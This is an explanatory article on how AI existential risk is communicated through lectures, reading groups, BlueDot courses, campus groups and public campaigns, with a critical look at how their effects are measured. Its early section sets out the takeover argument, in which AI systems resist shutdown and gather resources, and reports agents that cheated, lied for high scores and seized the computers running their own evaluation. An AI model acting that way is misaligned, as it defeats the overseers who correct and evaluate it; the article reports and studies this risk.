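# Raising awareness of AI risk through lectures, university courses and discussion groups

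## What awareness-raising about AI risk is and how it began

Awareness-raising about AI risk means telling people about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, in the expectation that this will change what they think or do. It usually takes the form of public lectures, university courses and facilitated discussion groups, in which a few people meet regularly to discuss set readings with someone who guides the conversation rather than lecturing. Research institutes, charities, student societies and campaign groups have run such events since the 2000s.

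They are mostly concerned with AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. The Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence open letter from 2023, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Organisers still hand it out. For example, it is on the pre-reading list for *The Doom Thesis*, a discussion evening advertised on the website Meetup.

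### The argument that talks and courses present

The argument draws on two older ideas, superintelligence and the technological singularity. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, whereas a chess program exceeds them in only one. The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines improve themselves so fast that the human future can no longer be predicted. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the reasoning behind it in the 1960s. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks would design better machines, which would design better ones again. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) found that careful accounts of the singularity share three elements (acceleration, a sharp break with the past, and superintelligence) but that the word covers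 two very different scenarios. AI risk talks address only the first, in which machines surpass people. In the second, people merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves.

The core argument is that a modern AI system may come to pursue something its makers did not intend, because developers train it by rewarding good results rather than writing out its goals line by line. Whatever it pursues, it has reasons to keep people from switching it off and to gather money, computing power or influence, since these would help it succeed. If it is also much better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, its resistance could succeed, and people would then have lost the control they need to correct the mistake. The system need not be malicious, and Eden stresses that serious accounts of the danger are about machines that are indifferent to people, not the robot uprising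 of films.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave reporters the first step of the argument: "We are not very good at directing the AI systems we create" (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*). He then presented the whole argument to a Toronto audience over three nights in November 2026. Wiblin (2026) published the lectures with an introduction in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano uses recent evidence to argue that training produces models that pursue high scores, that they increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. His main example is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation.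 In Wiblin's summary, the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over fully. Those are large differences, and a sceptic could fairly answer that they are most of what is in dispute.

Christiano told his audience that he had no model for calculating the odds and that any number expresses a subjective opinion. He then put the odds at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) also reported his estimates from September, of 4% for a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. The figures are compatible because the coin flip depends on a recklessness that Christiano does not expect, so a listener who remembers only "fifty percent" has misunderstood his view.

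Critics dispute the argument on several grounds. Eden notes that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's 2008 case for self-preservation as a basic drive of AI systems, the best-known one, rests on several assumptions. Eden also notes that some scholars regard the whole idea of a singularity as religious. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that superintelligence may come but sees no reason to think it would be a bigger break than earlier steps in evolution. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objects that the standard argument treats the danger as a technical failure to specify goals, when a superintelligence perfectly aligned with unregulated markets could also be disastrous for most people. On this view, a talk that covers only the technical problem omits the political one.

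### From a NASA symposium to book clubs

An early and influential public statement came in March 1993, when Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, addressed a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named human extinction as one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening. Yet he had little faith in warnings. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue, because the military and economic advantages are so great that a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. He allowed only that people could influence the starting conditions.

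AI risk gained a regular public event in 2006. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a press release that Eliezer Yudkowsky forwarded to a mailing list, announced a free one-day meeting in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored the meeting and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The speakers addressed both the promise and the dangers of AI. The keynote speaker, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, looked forward to a civilisation billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on existential risk. One of the Stanford hosts said that some people work to hasten the singularity while others think it unlikely or dangerous. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the meeting grew into an annual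 two-day conference with about 25 speakers and regularly more than 800 attendees. The conferences also covered robotics, longevity and brain scanning, and their speakers included people who later built AI, such as Demis Hassabis, who spoke in 2010.

MIRI then sold the Summit to Singularity University in a deal that closed in December 2012. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put much less effort into public outreach. It said that the Summits had brought its mission to thousands of people, but that it was not clear more outreach would add much. It also said that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were increasing their own outreach and had a university prestige that MIRI lacked.

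Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* led to a speaking tour and an online reading group. The Future of Humanity Institute (2014), his research group at Oxford, listed a US tour for September 2014 with stops at Microsoft, Google and a sold-out town hall in Seattle. Three days after the tour ended, the researcher Katja Grace opened the reading group for MIRI on the web forum LessWrong. Her announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, says the group would cover half a chapter a week, with a summary and questions posted every Monday and discussion in the comments. Newcomers were welcome, even if they had no time to read the book. The group covered 29 weekly topics, including why almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself.

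The AI safety discussion group in Cambridge, England, was open to anyone and was the only place in the city for newcomers to go, so it mixed beginners with experts. The beginners often left, and the experts learned little. In late 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo offered to write a curriculum. He and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, tested it from January to March 2021 with ten people who led AI safety groups around the world. That summer the student-linked group EA Cambridge opened the course to the public online. It expected about 50 applications, received more than 250, and took 168 participants with 28 facilitators. After an introduction to machine learning, participants read for about two hours a week and met for seven weekly discussions of an hour and a half, in groups of about five matched by background. They could then do an optional four-week project. The organisers planned another round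 for early 2022, with separate tracks for technical research and governance.

Large public lectures returned in 2024, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize that year, helped found the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Global Risk Institute's *AI Rising* records the first two lectures, which the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt gave that October. Christiano gave the third annual series.

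MIRI also returned to addressing the public. By 2025, in the newsletter item *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it was describing the book of that name by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, as its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". When the book came out in September, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered discussion questions and help for reading groups, possibly including free copies. In Toronto, georgia_berg's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” Toronto Reading Group* (2025) invited people to meet every Monday evening from 6 October. Helsinki Rationalish's *Reading Groups on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* advertised six-week groups starting in April, and Harvard had an event on the book in 2026.

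### Four aims

Organisers of these events have four aims, and they often pursue more than one at the same event, often without saying which. Informing means giving people an accurate picture of the issue, including what experts disagree about. Persuading means convincing them of a particular conclusion, usually that the risk is serious. Recruiting means getting people to work on the problem. It is part of what insiders call field-building, the effort to increase the number and skill of people who work on AI safety. Mobilising means getting people to act as citizens, by signing petitions, protesting or writing to a politician.

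These aims easily overlap. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* (2025) gives the purpose of the lectures as "to demystify AI for the public", which is informing, but the foundation describes its own mission as increasing awareness of "the catastrophic risks of AI", which assumes that the risks are real. In *San Diego book club for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a San Diego group stayed closer to informing by listing published objections to the book as optional reading. PauseAI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* announced eight book readings in four countries, at which people could learn about the book's warning and begin to support a treaty pausing frontier AI development. Within a few lines of his introduction to Christiano's lectures, Wiblin both recruits and mobilises, begging worried listeners to find a full-time job working on the problem or, failing that, to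 speak up about it loudly and in public.

The distinction matters because success looks different in each case. A student who takes a good course and concludes that the risk is small counts as a success if the aim was to inform, but as a failure if it was to persuade. Two new researchers from an audience of two hundred may be an excellent result for recruiters, but two more supporters would make almost no difference to a campaign that needs voters.

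### The chain from exposure to risk

Any effort to make AI safer by talking about it depends on a series of steps. People must hear the argument, change their beliefs, give the issue higher priority and act, and their actions must then affect the risk. MIRI expressed this reasoning when it launched the 2025 book, saying it believed a better-informed public could lead the world to deal with the danger.

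Many people will tell a pollster that AI could be catastrophic and then not think about it again for a month. Researchers use the term salience for how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, as distinct from whether they agree it matters when asked. In *Agenda-setting effects and attitude strength*, Kiousis and McCombs (2004) measured salience and attitude strength separately for 11 political figures. They found that more media coverage went with both higher salience and stronger attitudes, though a correlation cannot show which came first.

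Chains like this are an old idea in the study of persuasion. According to The Communication Initiative, the psychologist William McGuire split persuasion into twelve steps, beginning with exposure and attention. Hochheimer, writing about a heart disease prevention programme at Stanford, reported that mass media can change knowledge and attitudes, but that combining media with personal persuasion works best for changing behaviour too. If that holds for AI, it favours discussion groups over lectures. The steps can also happen in a different order. *Marketing communication hierarchy effects*, a study of advertising, describes cases in which people act first and adjust their attitudes afterwards, much as someone might sign a petition to please a friend and only later come to believe in it.

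Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people hear a lecture and 70% of those remaining pass each later link in the chain. Then 700 come to take the risk more seriously, 490 move it up their list of concerns, 343 do something, and 240 do something that makes a difference. Losing 30% at each link removes about three quarters of the audience. If 50% pass each link, about 60 people remain, and if 30% do, eight remain. If 180 of the 240 would have acted anyway, because they read the news or have worried friends, the lecture accounts for only 60. This is its counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it.

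La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reported that Hinton found Christiano's lectures terrifying and planned to pass the message to a group of government leaders that Friday. But Hinton had co-founded the lecture series, and in December 2024 he had already put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%, so it is hard to say how much the lectures influenced him.

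Unlike the earlier links, the last one can fail for everyone at once. If Vinge was right that even terrified governments could not stop the race, every earlier link could hold without reducing the risk. Action can also backfire, and a more persuasive lecture would then do more harm.

### How organisers measure a change of mind

Most evidence on the early links comes from before-and-after surveys, in which an organiser asks the same people the same questions before and after an event and measures how each person's answers change. This is cheap and more useful than only asking people afterwards whether they enjoyed the event. Some organisers ask both questions at the end ("how likely were you then, and how likely are you now?"). The Cambridge team did this for questions about careers in 2021, reasoning that people asked when they applied might exaggerate their commitment to win a place. This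 approach relies on people remembering their earlier view correctly.

A before-and-after survey cannot show what caused a change in participants' views. Christiano said in November 2026 that his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress had risen from a half to about two thirds within two months, and he had not been taking a course. Students taking a course in those months might have changed their views just as much by following the news. A survey can account for this by including a comparison group of similar people who did not take part and who answer the same questions at the same times. The effect of the event is the difference between the two groups' changes. Ideally, people are assigned to the groups at random.

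When chance does not decide who attends, the audience is self-selected, and people who choose to come already differ from those who do not. MIRI's *2013 in Review*, for example, reports that about 65 people came to one of its two public events that year and about 75 to the other, and that most were close friends of the organisation. High concern in such an audience would not show that a lecture had any effect, and even if the lecture did change their views, it might not have the same effect on strangers. Self-selection also affects the second questionnaire, because the people who drop out or ignore it are probably not the most enthusiastic ones.

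Demand effects are the tendency of participants to give the answer they think the organiser wants. They are a particular worry here because the person handing out the form has often just spent an hour explaining why people should be concerned about AI. Adding a comparison group that stays at home does not remove the problem, because its members have no speaker to please. It helps to have someone other than the organiser collect anonymous answers, and to ask again months later. Recording what people did is better still, because actions are harder to fake out of politeness than answers.

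## The case for discussion courses that recruit people into AI safety work

Recruiting organisers' case for small discussion courses starts from the claim that AI safety lacks capable people more than it lacks ideas or money. These organisers need to find the few people in a group who could do useful work in the field and prepare them to do it.

### Why capable people might be the scarce thing

The field is small. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that grew out of the Cambridge course, wants much faster growth. In *Startup studio*, its staff estimate that about 2,000 people work full time on AI safety and say that the number must reach 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst outcomes. That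 would be a fiftyfold rise in about five years, compared with a roughly thirtyfold rise from a tiny base over the previous eight. The target is a belief with no calculation behind it, but it shows how large BlueDot's staff think the shortage is.

80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact argue that AI safety is short of exceptional people, even though many people want to work in it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, and BlueDot writes in *A BlueDot incubator v1* that more talented people are interested than existing organisations can absorb. They consider applicant numbers misleading because only a small fraction of applicants have what employers want, those few tend to get several offers, and the second-best candidate is often much worse than the best. BlueDot adds that some of the people it finds should start new organisations, which would then employ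 others. A course meant to address this shortage has to identify exceptional people as well as teach them.

Universities seem like an obvious place to find recruits. Advocates of campus groups argued in 2022 that students are still choosing what to do with their lives, and that the vast majority, even of those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. They also thought that research talent is very unevenly spread, with the most influential machine learning researchers having about a thousand times as many highly influential citations as others. If that is right, teaching many students who never enter the field can be worthwhile if one does.

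### The multiplier argument

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) gives the standard argument for recruiting people into AI safety instead of spending that time on the work yourself. Its author, Asya Bergal, makes grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work. Bergal argues that if you use a little of your working time to get an equally talented friend to do AI safety work for the rest of their life, you nearly double your lifetime contribution.

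If a whole career of direct work counts as 1, a recruiter who gives up a share *f* of that career, and thereby raises by *p* the chance that an equally able friend devotes a career to the field, produces an expected 1 − *f* + *p*. This is better than doing only direct work whenever *p* is larger than *f*. For example, someone who gives up one year of a forty-year career needs to raise the friend's chance by just over 2.5 percentage points.

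The argument depends heavily on the word "equally" and on the assumption that the friend's other plans were worth nothing to the cause. It also requires that there be a job for the friend. If the friend takes a post that somebody nearly as good would have filled, the gain is the difference between the two candidates, not a whole career. The argument therefore also depends heavily on the claim that the best applicant is much better than the second-best.

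The argument also depends on people being persuadable. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe the hopeful view that students put so little thought into their careers that strong arguments about AI risk will be enough to redirect many of them. This view helped convince Josh to start a group at the University of British Columbia, but the group's results made him doubt it. Bergal makes the weaker claim that cheap and simple interventions reliably influence careers, and supports it with a survey. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers, without prompting them with a list. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

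These numbers are striking, but everyone in the survey had already entered the field or was close to it, so the results don't show how many people went through the same groups and did something else. The university groups also included general effective altruism societies, which try to work out how to do the most good and treat AI as one cause among several. Only five respondents named the online version of the Cambridge course, against 82 for university groups. The course was still new in 2023, but this evidence suggests that the campus meetings mattered more than the curriculum.

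80,000 Hours applies the multiplier to BlueDot. By its count, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. It assumes the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people just 10% more likely to join the field, which would be worth nearly 100 careers from a team of seven. But the whole field has something like two to three thousand full-time people, according to an October 2026 interview that BlueDot Impact published with its chief executive, Dewi Erwan. Nearly 1,000 alumni would then be a third to a half of everyone in it. Either 80,000 Hours is counting roles more broadly, or people entering the field now routinely take the course. In the second case, many of them would have joined anyway, and 10% could be far too high.

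Even at 1%, the result would be about ten careers for seven staff, which is not obviously a bad result. The argument can hold even if the numbers are much too optimistic, as long as the recruits are good and the jobs exist.

### From an open reading group to a fixed curriculum

Bergal offers a reason to run a course rather than hand out books or give talks. She speculates that people can follow an argument online for years in an abstract, detached way, and that meeting others at the same stage of life makes a career change feel like a real possibility. She also thinks that programmes and events can work without being exceptionally good, whereas written material has to be, so more people are capable of running them.

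The old discussion group in Cambridge had not worked, because beginners got lost and experts got bored. Each meeting covered a different paper or blog post, and newcomers could not tell whether they needed to know machine learning. Regulars had large, random gaps in their knowledge, since what they had read depended on which weeks they came. The alternative was to spend months or years reading blogs alone, trying to work out who was researching what and why. The organisers compared the situation to a physicist telling people that quantum physics is exciting and that they should contribute, when no university teaches it.

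Richard Ngo's curriculum gave all participants the same readings, with later ones building on earlier ones, and meeting in fixed groups gave them a reason to do the reading. About 120 of the 168 participants in summer 2021 attended at least three quarters of the discussions. The 83 who completed the final form rated the discussions 7.8 out of 10, the readings 7.5 and the exercises 5.7. Participants did not do the exercises because facilitators mostly didn't ask about them in the meetings.

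Some participants also said that the sessions made the danger feel like a real concern, because people they had met and liked took it seriously. The organisers counted this as a benefit, which it is if the danger is real, but meeting every week with people who believe something makes it easier to believe whether or not it is true. The organisers saw part of this problem. They listed as an open question whether someone should run a separate programme that weighed the arguments for and against AI safety, rather than introducing the arguments in favour.

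### How a course runs today

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes its entry course, which covers the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), what could go wrong, and what might be done about it. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* describes a second course, on research methods, for people who already understand roughly how developers train language models. Both courses are free.

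Applicants to the entry course need no particular CV. BlueDot says it cares about what people will do next, and recent groups have included teachers and lawyers as well as engineers. But the course page addresses readers who have already read essays and watched talks, and who do not think the companies building AGI have a serious plan for making it go well. Applicants have therefore taken the first step or two from exposure to action before they apply.

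Selecting applicants well is hard. In 2021 the Cambridge team asked open-ended questions, such as what applicants would like to learn. Some people wrote a lot and others a single sentence, and the team believes it turned away good candidates just because their answers were brief. It later switched to more explicit questions.

To group participants, the Cambridge team ranked them by knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage, then divided the ranking into blocks of 15. This let people with similar backgrounds discuss a reading without one of them having to teach the rest. A scheduling program then looked for three weekly times that would each suit five participants and a facilitator, though the online calendar it used did not work for anyone in India. BlueDot now asks applicants when they are free and tries to find a group that fits, and the separate technical course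 partly sorts people by background.

For each session, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour video meeting with a facilitator. Chris Strahle, a doctor who has led groups on biosecurity, described the facilitator's job in a guide that BlueDot Impact published in August 2026. Two days before the meeting, he reminds participants to prepare and asks which part of the exercise each has chosen, so that they do not all prepare the same one. He also writes his own answers to the exercises, because he finds that having them makes it much easier to challenge someone constructively. Participants write what they learned and what still puzzles them in a shared document, and spend the first few minutes of the meeting commenting on each other's notes.

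During the meeting he calls on people roughly in order but sometimes lets someone who has not yet spoken go next. When someone has talked for a minute or two, he raises a virtual hand to signal that they should finish within two sentences or 30 seconds. If they do not, he summarises their point and moves on. Participants explain their prepared exercises to each other in small breakout rooms, and he drops in with his microphone off. At the end the group divides up the next session's exercises. The big change since 2021 is that the exercises are now part of the meeting, so a participant who skips them has nothing to present.

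Strahle used to let people who had not done the reading listen in silence. He found that this still disrupted the session and that they often came unprepared again, so he now asks them to reschedule and tell him what got in the way. BlueDot Impact also has a formal attendance policy, and gives a certificate to participants who complete the entry course. In Cambridge, a few groups dwindled to nothing while others thrived. The organisers concluded that they should have acted sooner when someone missed more than one session, and should have broken up failing groups and moved the remaining members.

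BlueDot describes itself as running "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for promising participants during the course and introduce them to hiring managers and the people who run research fellowships. They also make small, fast grants. Graduates of the technical course can apply for a 30-hour project with an expert mentor, which gives them a piece of work to show employers. Books and lectures cannot provide this kind of help. It also means that BlueDot is assessing participants as possible recruits while teaching them about the risk, so a participant who wants an introduction has some reason not to sound too sceptical.

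### Six days or six weeks

BlueDot's technical course takes 30 hours, either five hours a day for six days or five hours a week for six weeks. The entry course is one unit shorter, at five days or five weeks. BlueDot offers the faster version to people who can free up a week and want to move quickly, and the slower one to people with other commitments. It says both versions cover the same content and lead to the same outcome.

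That may be true of the syllabus, but I would not expect it to be true of the experience.

The weekly version gives people days between meetings to reread, argue with friends or change their minds, and the Cambridge participants advised their successors to read several days ahead for this reason. Someone who falls ill for two days during the six-day version misses a third of the course. But a six-week course gives people many more chances to stop attending.

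The two versions will also attract different people. Those who can clear a whole week are more likely to be between jobs, on a university break or already planning a career change. If graduates of the fast version changed careers more often, self-selection could explain the whole difference. BlueDot could test this by randomly assigning applicants who are happy with either version.

### How campus groups work

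Student groups run much the same course. At the University of British Columbia, Lucy and Josh began with a launch event that drew more than 50 people, three of whom offered to volunteer on the spot. Their introductory course met weekly in groups of six to eight for two hours over dinner. Participants read silently for about an hour, then discussed the reading for an hour, and had no homework.

Georgia Tech was an early success story for advocates of campus groups. In spring 2022 its effective altruism society ran the Cambridge curriculum for 33 people. About 15 of them afterwards planned to work in AI safety, although these were only plans, reported by people who wanted the programme to spread. The course also reached new students, since about 30 of the 33 had no earlier contact with the society.

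By 2024–25 the university had a dedicated AI Safety Initiative. Yixiong and Parv, in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, report more than 160 applications that year and 16 groups of six to eight students, who met for 90 minutes a week over six weeks. They estimate that over 90% of the initiative's organisers and engaged members had taken the course, but that fewer than 20% of course participants became engaged members. The course had roughly 100 to 130 students, so at most about 25 became engaged members, which may be enough if the aim is recruitment.

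The next step for those 25 depends on what the group can offer. Georgia Tech's organisers started technical study groups with materials from ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, and eight people joined in the first months. The organisers had long struggled to offer research because no professor was actively interested in the topic. In April 2025 they tried pairing faculty mentors with experienced student organisers, who acted as managers. More than 30 students responded to the call, and six projects ran that summer.

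With more staff time, student groups at Harvard and MIT expanded quickly. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written in late 2022, the two groups went within three months from about 15 students reading papers together to running an introductory course with more than 230 applicants. They enrolled about 130 people in 13 reading groups, and all but one of their reading-group facilitators had done research on their group's topic. More than a dozen organisers each gave over ten hours a week. They advertised the technical puzzles first and the moral importance second, and asked members to recommend the course to friends by direct message.

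Even so, only about 60 of the 130 were still attending when the organisers wrote their update. Dropout was worse at MIT, where the course started later and had no office to meet in. The organisers also blamed the syllabus, which didn't reach interpretability (research into what happens inside a neural network) until weeks seven and eight. Many participants liked that material best, but many others had already left.

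The two groups also held retreats, with 85 attendees in all, where students met researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Several participants said afterwards that they were much more likely to pursue a career in the field. In one of the stories Bergal collected, a student named Adam joined the Harvard reading group, made most of his close friends there, and met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at a retreat. He then took a research fellowship at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and left university for a time to stay on. Bergal chose stories of people she thinks are doing valuable work, so they don't show how often students who join these groups end up working in the field.

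### Where organisers disagree

Organisers from 13 university groups have pooled their opinions, partly through a workshop vote among about 15 of them, which included some half votes. They offered the results as rough early guesses.

The organisers voted 9 to 2 for doing the reading during the session, as Harvard and MIT did, because many students do not read properly at home. BlueDot instead asks people to prepare beforehand and reschedules those who have not. Both can be right, since a professional who has applied for a demanding course is more likely to prepare than a student who came partly for dinner. The organisers also voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses, and thought that an application should take at least 15 minutes, to deter people who would drop out.

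The organisers voted 9 to 3 against putting talent above motivation when selecting participants, for example by turning away a keen applicant with no background in computing. If exceptional ability is the scarce thing, however, courses ought to select for talent. The organisers were divided on whether demanding engineering bootcamps are worth running on campus (5 to 3.5 in favour) and on whether research projects are a good next step after the introductory course (7 to 5 in favour). Those who doubted the research projects pointed out that few groups have good mentors and that universities often provide better first experiences of research.

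Advice to new groups in 2022 included leaving the phrases "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to seem more mainstream. The later organisers voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should mention catastrophic risk openly. But they voted 8 to 3.5 against being as truthful as possible in outreach, "including being ~doomy". The wording ties truthfulness to gloom, so some of the 8 may have been rejecting only the gloom. Still, this vote is much harder for an organiser who wants to recruit people than for one who wants to inform them, because a recruiter can lose a good candidate by frightening them.

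### Scale and money in 2026

According to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact began with reading groups in 2021, ran its first course for 400 participants in 2022, and trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The total had passed 10,000 by 2026 and is now 12,000, according to the page for its entry course. Some of these people studied biosecurity rather than AI. BlueDot has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants, and it plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. Other groups use its curriculum too. For example, AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* takes 10 to 12 people and meets in person for three hours on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026.

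The number of campus groups with significant AI safety activities has also grown, from about 16 in early 2022 to around 70 by the time the 13 groups compared notes. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 to support them, used to help 15 student organisers a semester and now helps more than 100. In 2026 it announced $50 million in funding from Coefficient Giving over two years. It also runs SPAR, which pairs beginners with research mentors. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, though Kairos says more of them are now low quality.

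Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. So most of the people making the case for recruitment either fund it or are paid to do it. Their financial interest is a reason to check their numbers, but not to dismiss them, because they also know the field better than anyone else.

With this much money available, the field's shortages have changed. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, argued that one of the largest gaps was in competent generalists who can manage programmes, run organisations or start them. 80,000 Hours reports their estimate that the field would train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of any other kind. It also describes a policy institute that received thousands of applications for a fellowship, while only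 a few qualified people applied for the job of running it. This is awkward for courses that have spent years steering talented students towards research. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* remarks that the most valuable careers to come out of these groups have often been those of the organisers, which may be partly because running a group is practice for the jobs that are now hard to fill.

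Recruiters also disagree about whether students can be ready before powerful AI arrives. Yixiong and Parv expected a good first-year student to need at least two years to gain the technical skill for a job in industry, while they thought most graduate students need only change their research topic. They decided in 2025 to put less effort into undergraduates because they thought powerful AI might arrive soon. Kairos had the same worry when it began, and estimated that its best participants would take one to three years to make a difference. It now estimates five to nine months for the most promising ones, and is expanding its work with university groups. It says the estimate has fallen partly because more of these participants are taking serious personal risks to start sooner, including dropping out of university.

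## The case for informing the general public

Organisers who address the general public believe that only governments can restrain AI companies, and that governments will do so only under pressure from voters. They therefore want to reach very many ordinary people, rather than the few exceptional ones that recruiters look for.

### The argument from public pressure

The argument has four premises:

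1. Most people have not connected AI with human extinction.
2. They become concerned when someone explains the danger to them.
3. Concerned people support regulation.
4. Public support for regulation moves governments to act.

Noah Wilson, who went on to run public workshops, argues against leaving the problem to researchers. He says that AI is improving much faster than the research that could make it safe, and that competition gives companies a strong incentive to keep going. Researchers therefore need more time, which he thinks only political pressure can give them. On this view, even people who expect a technical solution should want the public to be worried.

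Estimates of how many people connect AI with extinction depend on the question asked. Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation that publicises such risks. Shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he put awareness among the US public at around 15%. By autumn 2026, according to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, 64% of US voters polled said AI was at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival, yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published by 80,000 Hours in November 2026, says that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not prominent enough in their minds. If so, telling people that the danger exists achieves less than it did a few years ago, and organisers should aim to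 move it up people's list of worries.

After many conversations with friends and family, Wilson came to believe that people worry about AI risk once they understand it. Some told him people always fear new technology and the catastrophe never comes. He answered that mass concern is part of the reason nuclear catastrophe never came. Others said a machine has no desires, so he explained why a system with almost any goal has reasons to stop people switching it off. He then ran a pilot study in which 79 of 100 people said a text that takes about three minutes to read had made them more concerned, though 20 of the 100 were his friends and relatives. He concluded that sceptics mostly fail to understand the risks rather than disagree about them. That conclusion is too convenient, since some of the best-known critics understand the argument well.

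About 80% of Wilson's readers also said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But a voter who worries about jobs or scams may be satisfied by a law that does nothing about loss of control. 80,000 Hours advises people who fear extinction to say so directly when they contact a politician, so that the politician's office doesn't group them with everyone else who dislikes AI.

The case depends most on the last premise. 80,000 Hours argues that politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster that people had warned them about. It also argues that a determined US government could stop the race fairly easily. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips that come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. China might agree to a treaty if it also felt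 the danger. If it did not, the US could offer concessions, make threats or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects. Sabotage between two nuclear powers is itself dangerous, so public pressure that led to it might not make the world safer overall.

Wilson says that public concern has historically driven government action, not the reverse, and hopes AI safety will become as high a priority as nuclear non-proliferation. Barten blames low awareness for the failure of laws such as SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. This example is less helpful to the argument, because California's legislature passed the bill in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. The legislators had acted without the greater public awareness that the argument says they need.

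Public pressure may work even if most people don't take part. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which over 90% of US congressional staff said that a constituent's visit or personalised email would help sway an undecided member, and adds that on most issues offices hear from almost nobody. PauseAI's sample campaign plan for local groups has a target of 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents, plus ten opinion pieces or letters in local newspapers. Fifty callers in each of the 435 House districts would come to about 22,000 people, which is within reach of a national movement but not of a single lecture.

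### Who makes the argument

Existential Risk Observatory announced itself in 2021, aiming to reduce extinction risks "by informing the public debate". It thought researchers were neglecting this work because they understandably put their research first. Its target was to raise the number of articles in major Dutch news outlets that mention existential risk by at least 25%, which measures exposure but none of the later steps.

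MIRI now aims to "inform the world about the situation and what needs to be done". In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said more bluntly that it wants "to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". So for MIRI, informing people includes persuading them of a particular policy.

The AI Safety Awareness Project, a US nonprofit that runs free public workshops, sums up its approach as "Knowledge → Opinion → Voice". The motto leaves open which opinion people should form, which suits a group that works in public libraries. In an appeal for volunteers, the group, also known as the AI Safety Awareness Foundation, wrote that the first step towards better AI laws "is a better informed constituency".

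Campaign groups favour informing the general public. PauseAI Global describes itself as a federation of local groups and chapters that call for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards exist. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says that a treaty requires public awareness, then public support, and finally politicians who feel responsible. PauseAI UK says that it exists "to transform loose public concern into a focused political force". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported in September 2026 that PauseAI Global and its US counterpart had recently split acrimoniously.

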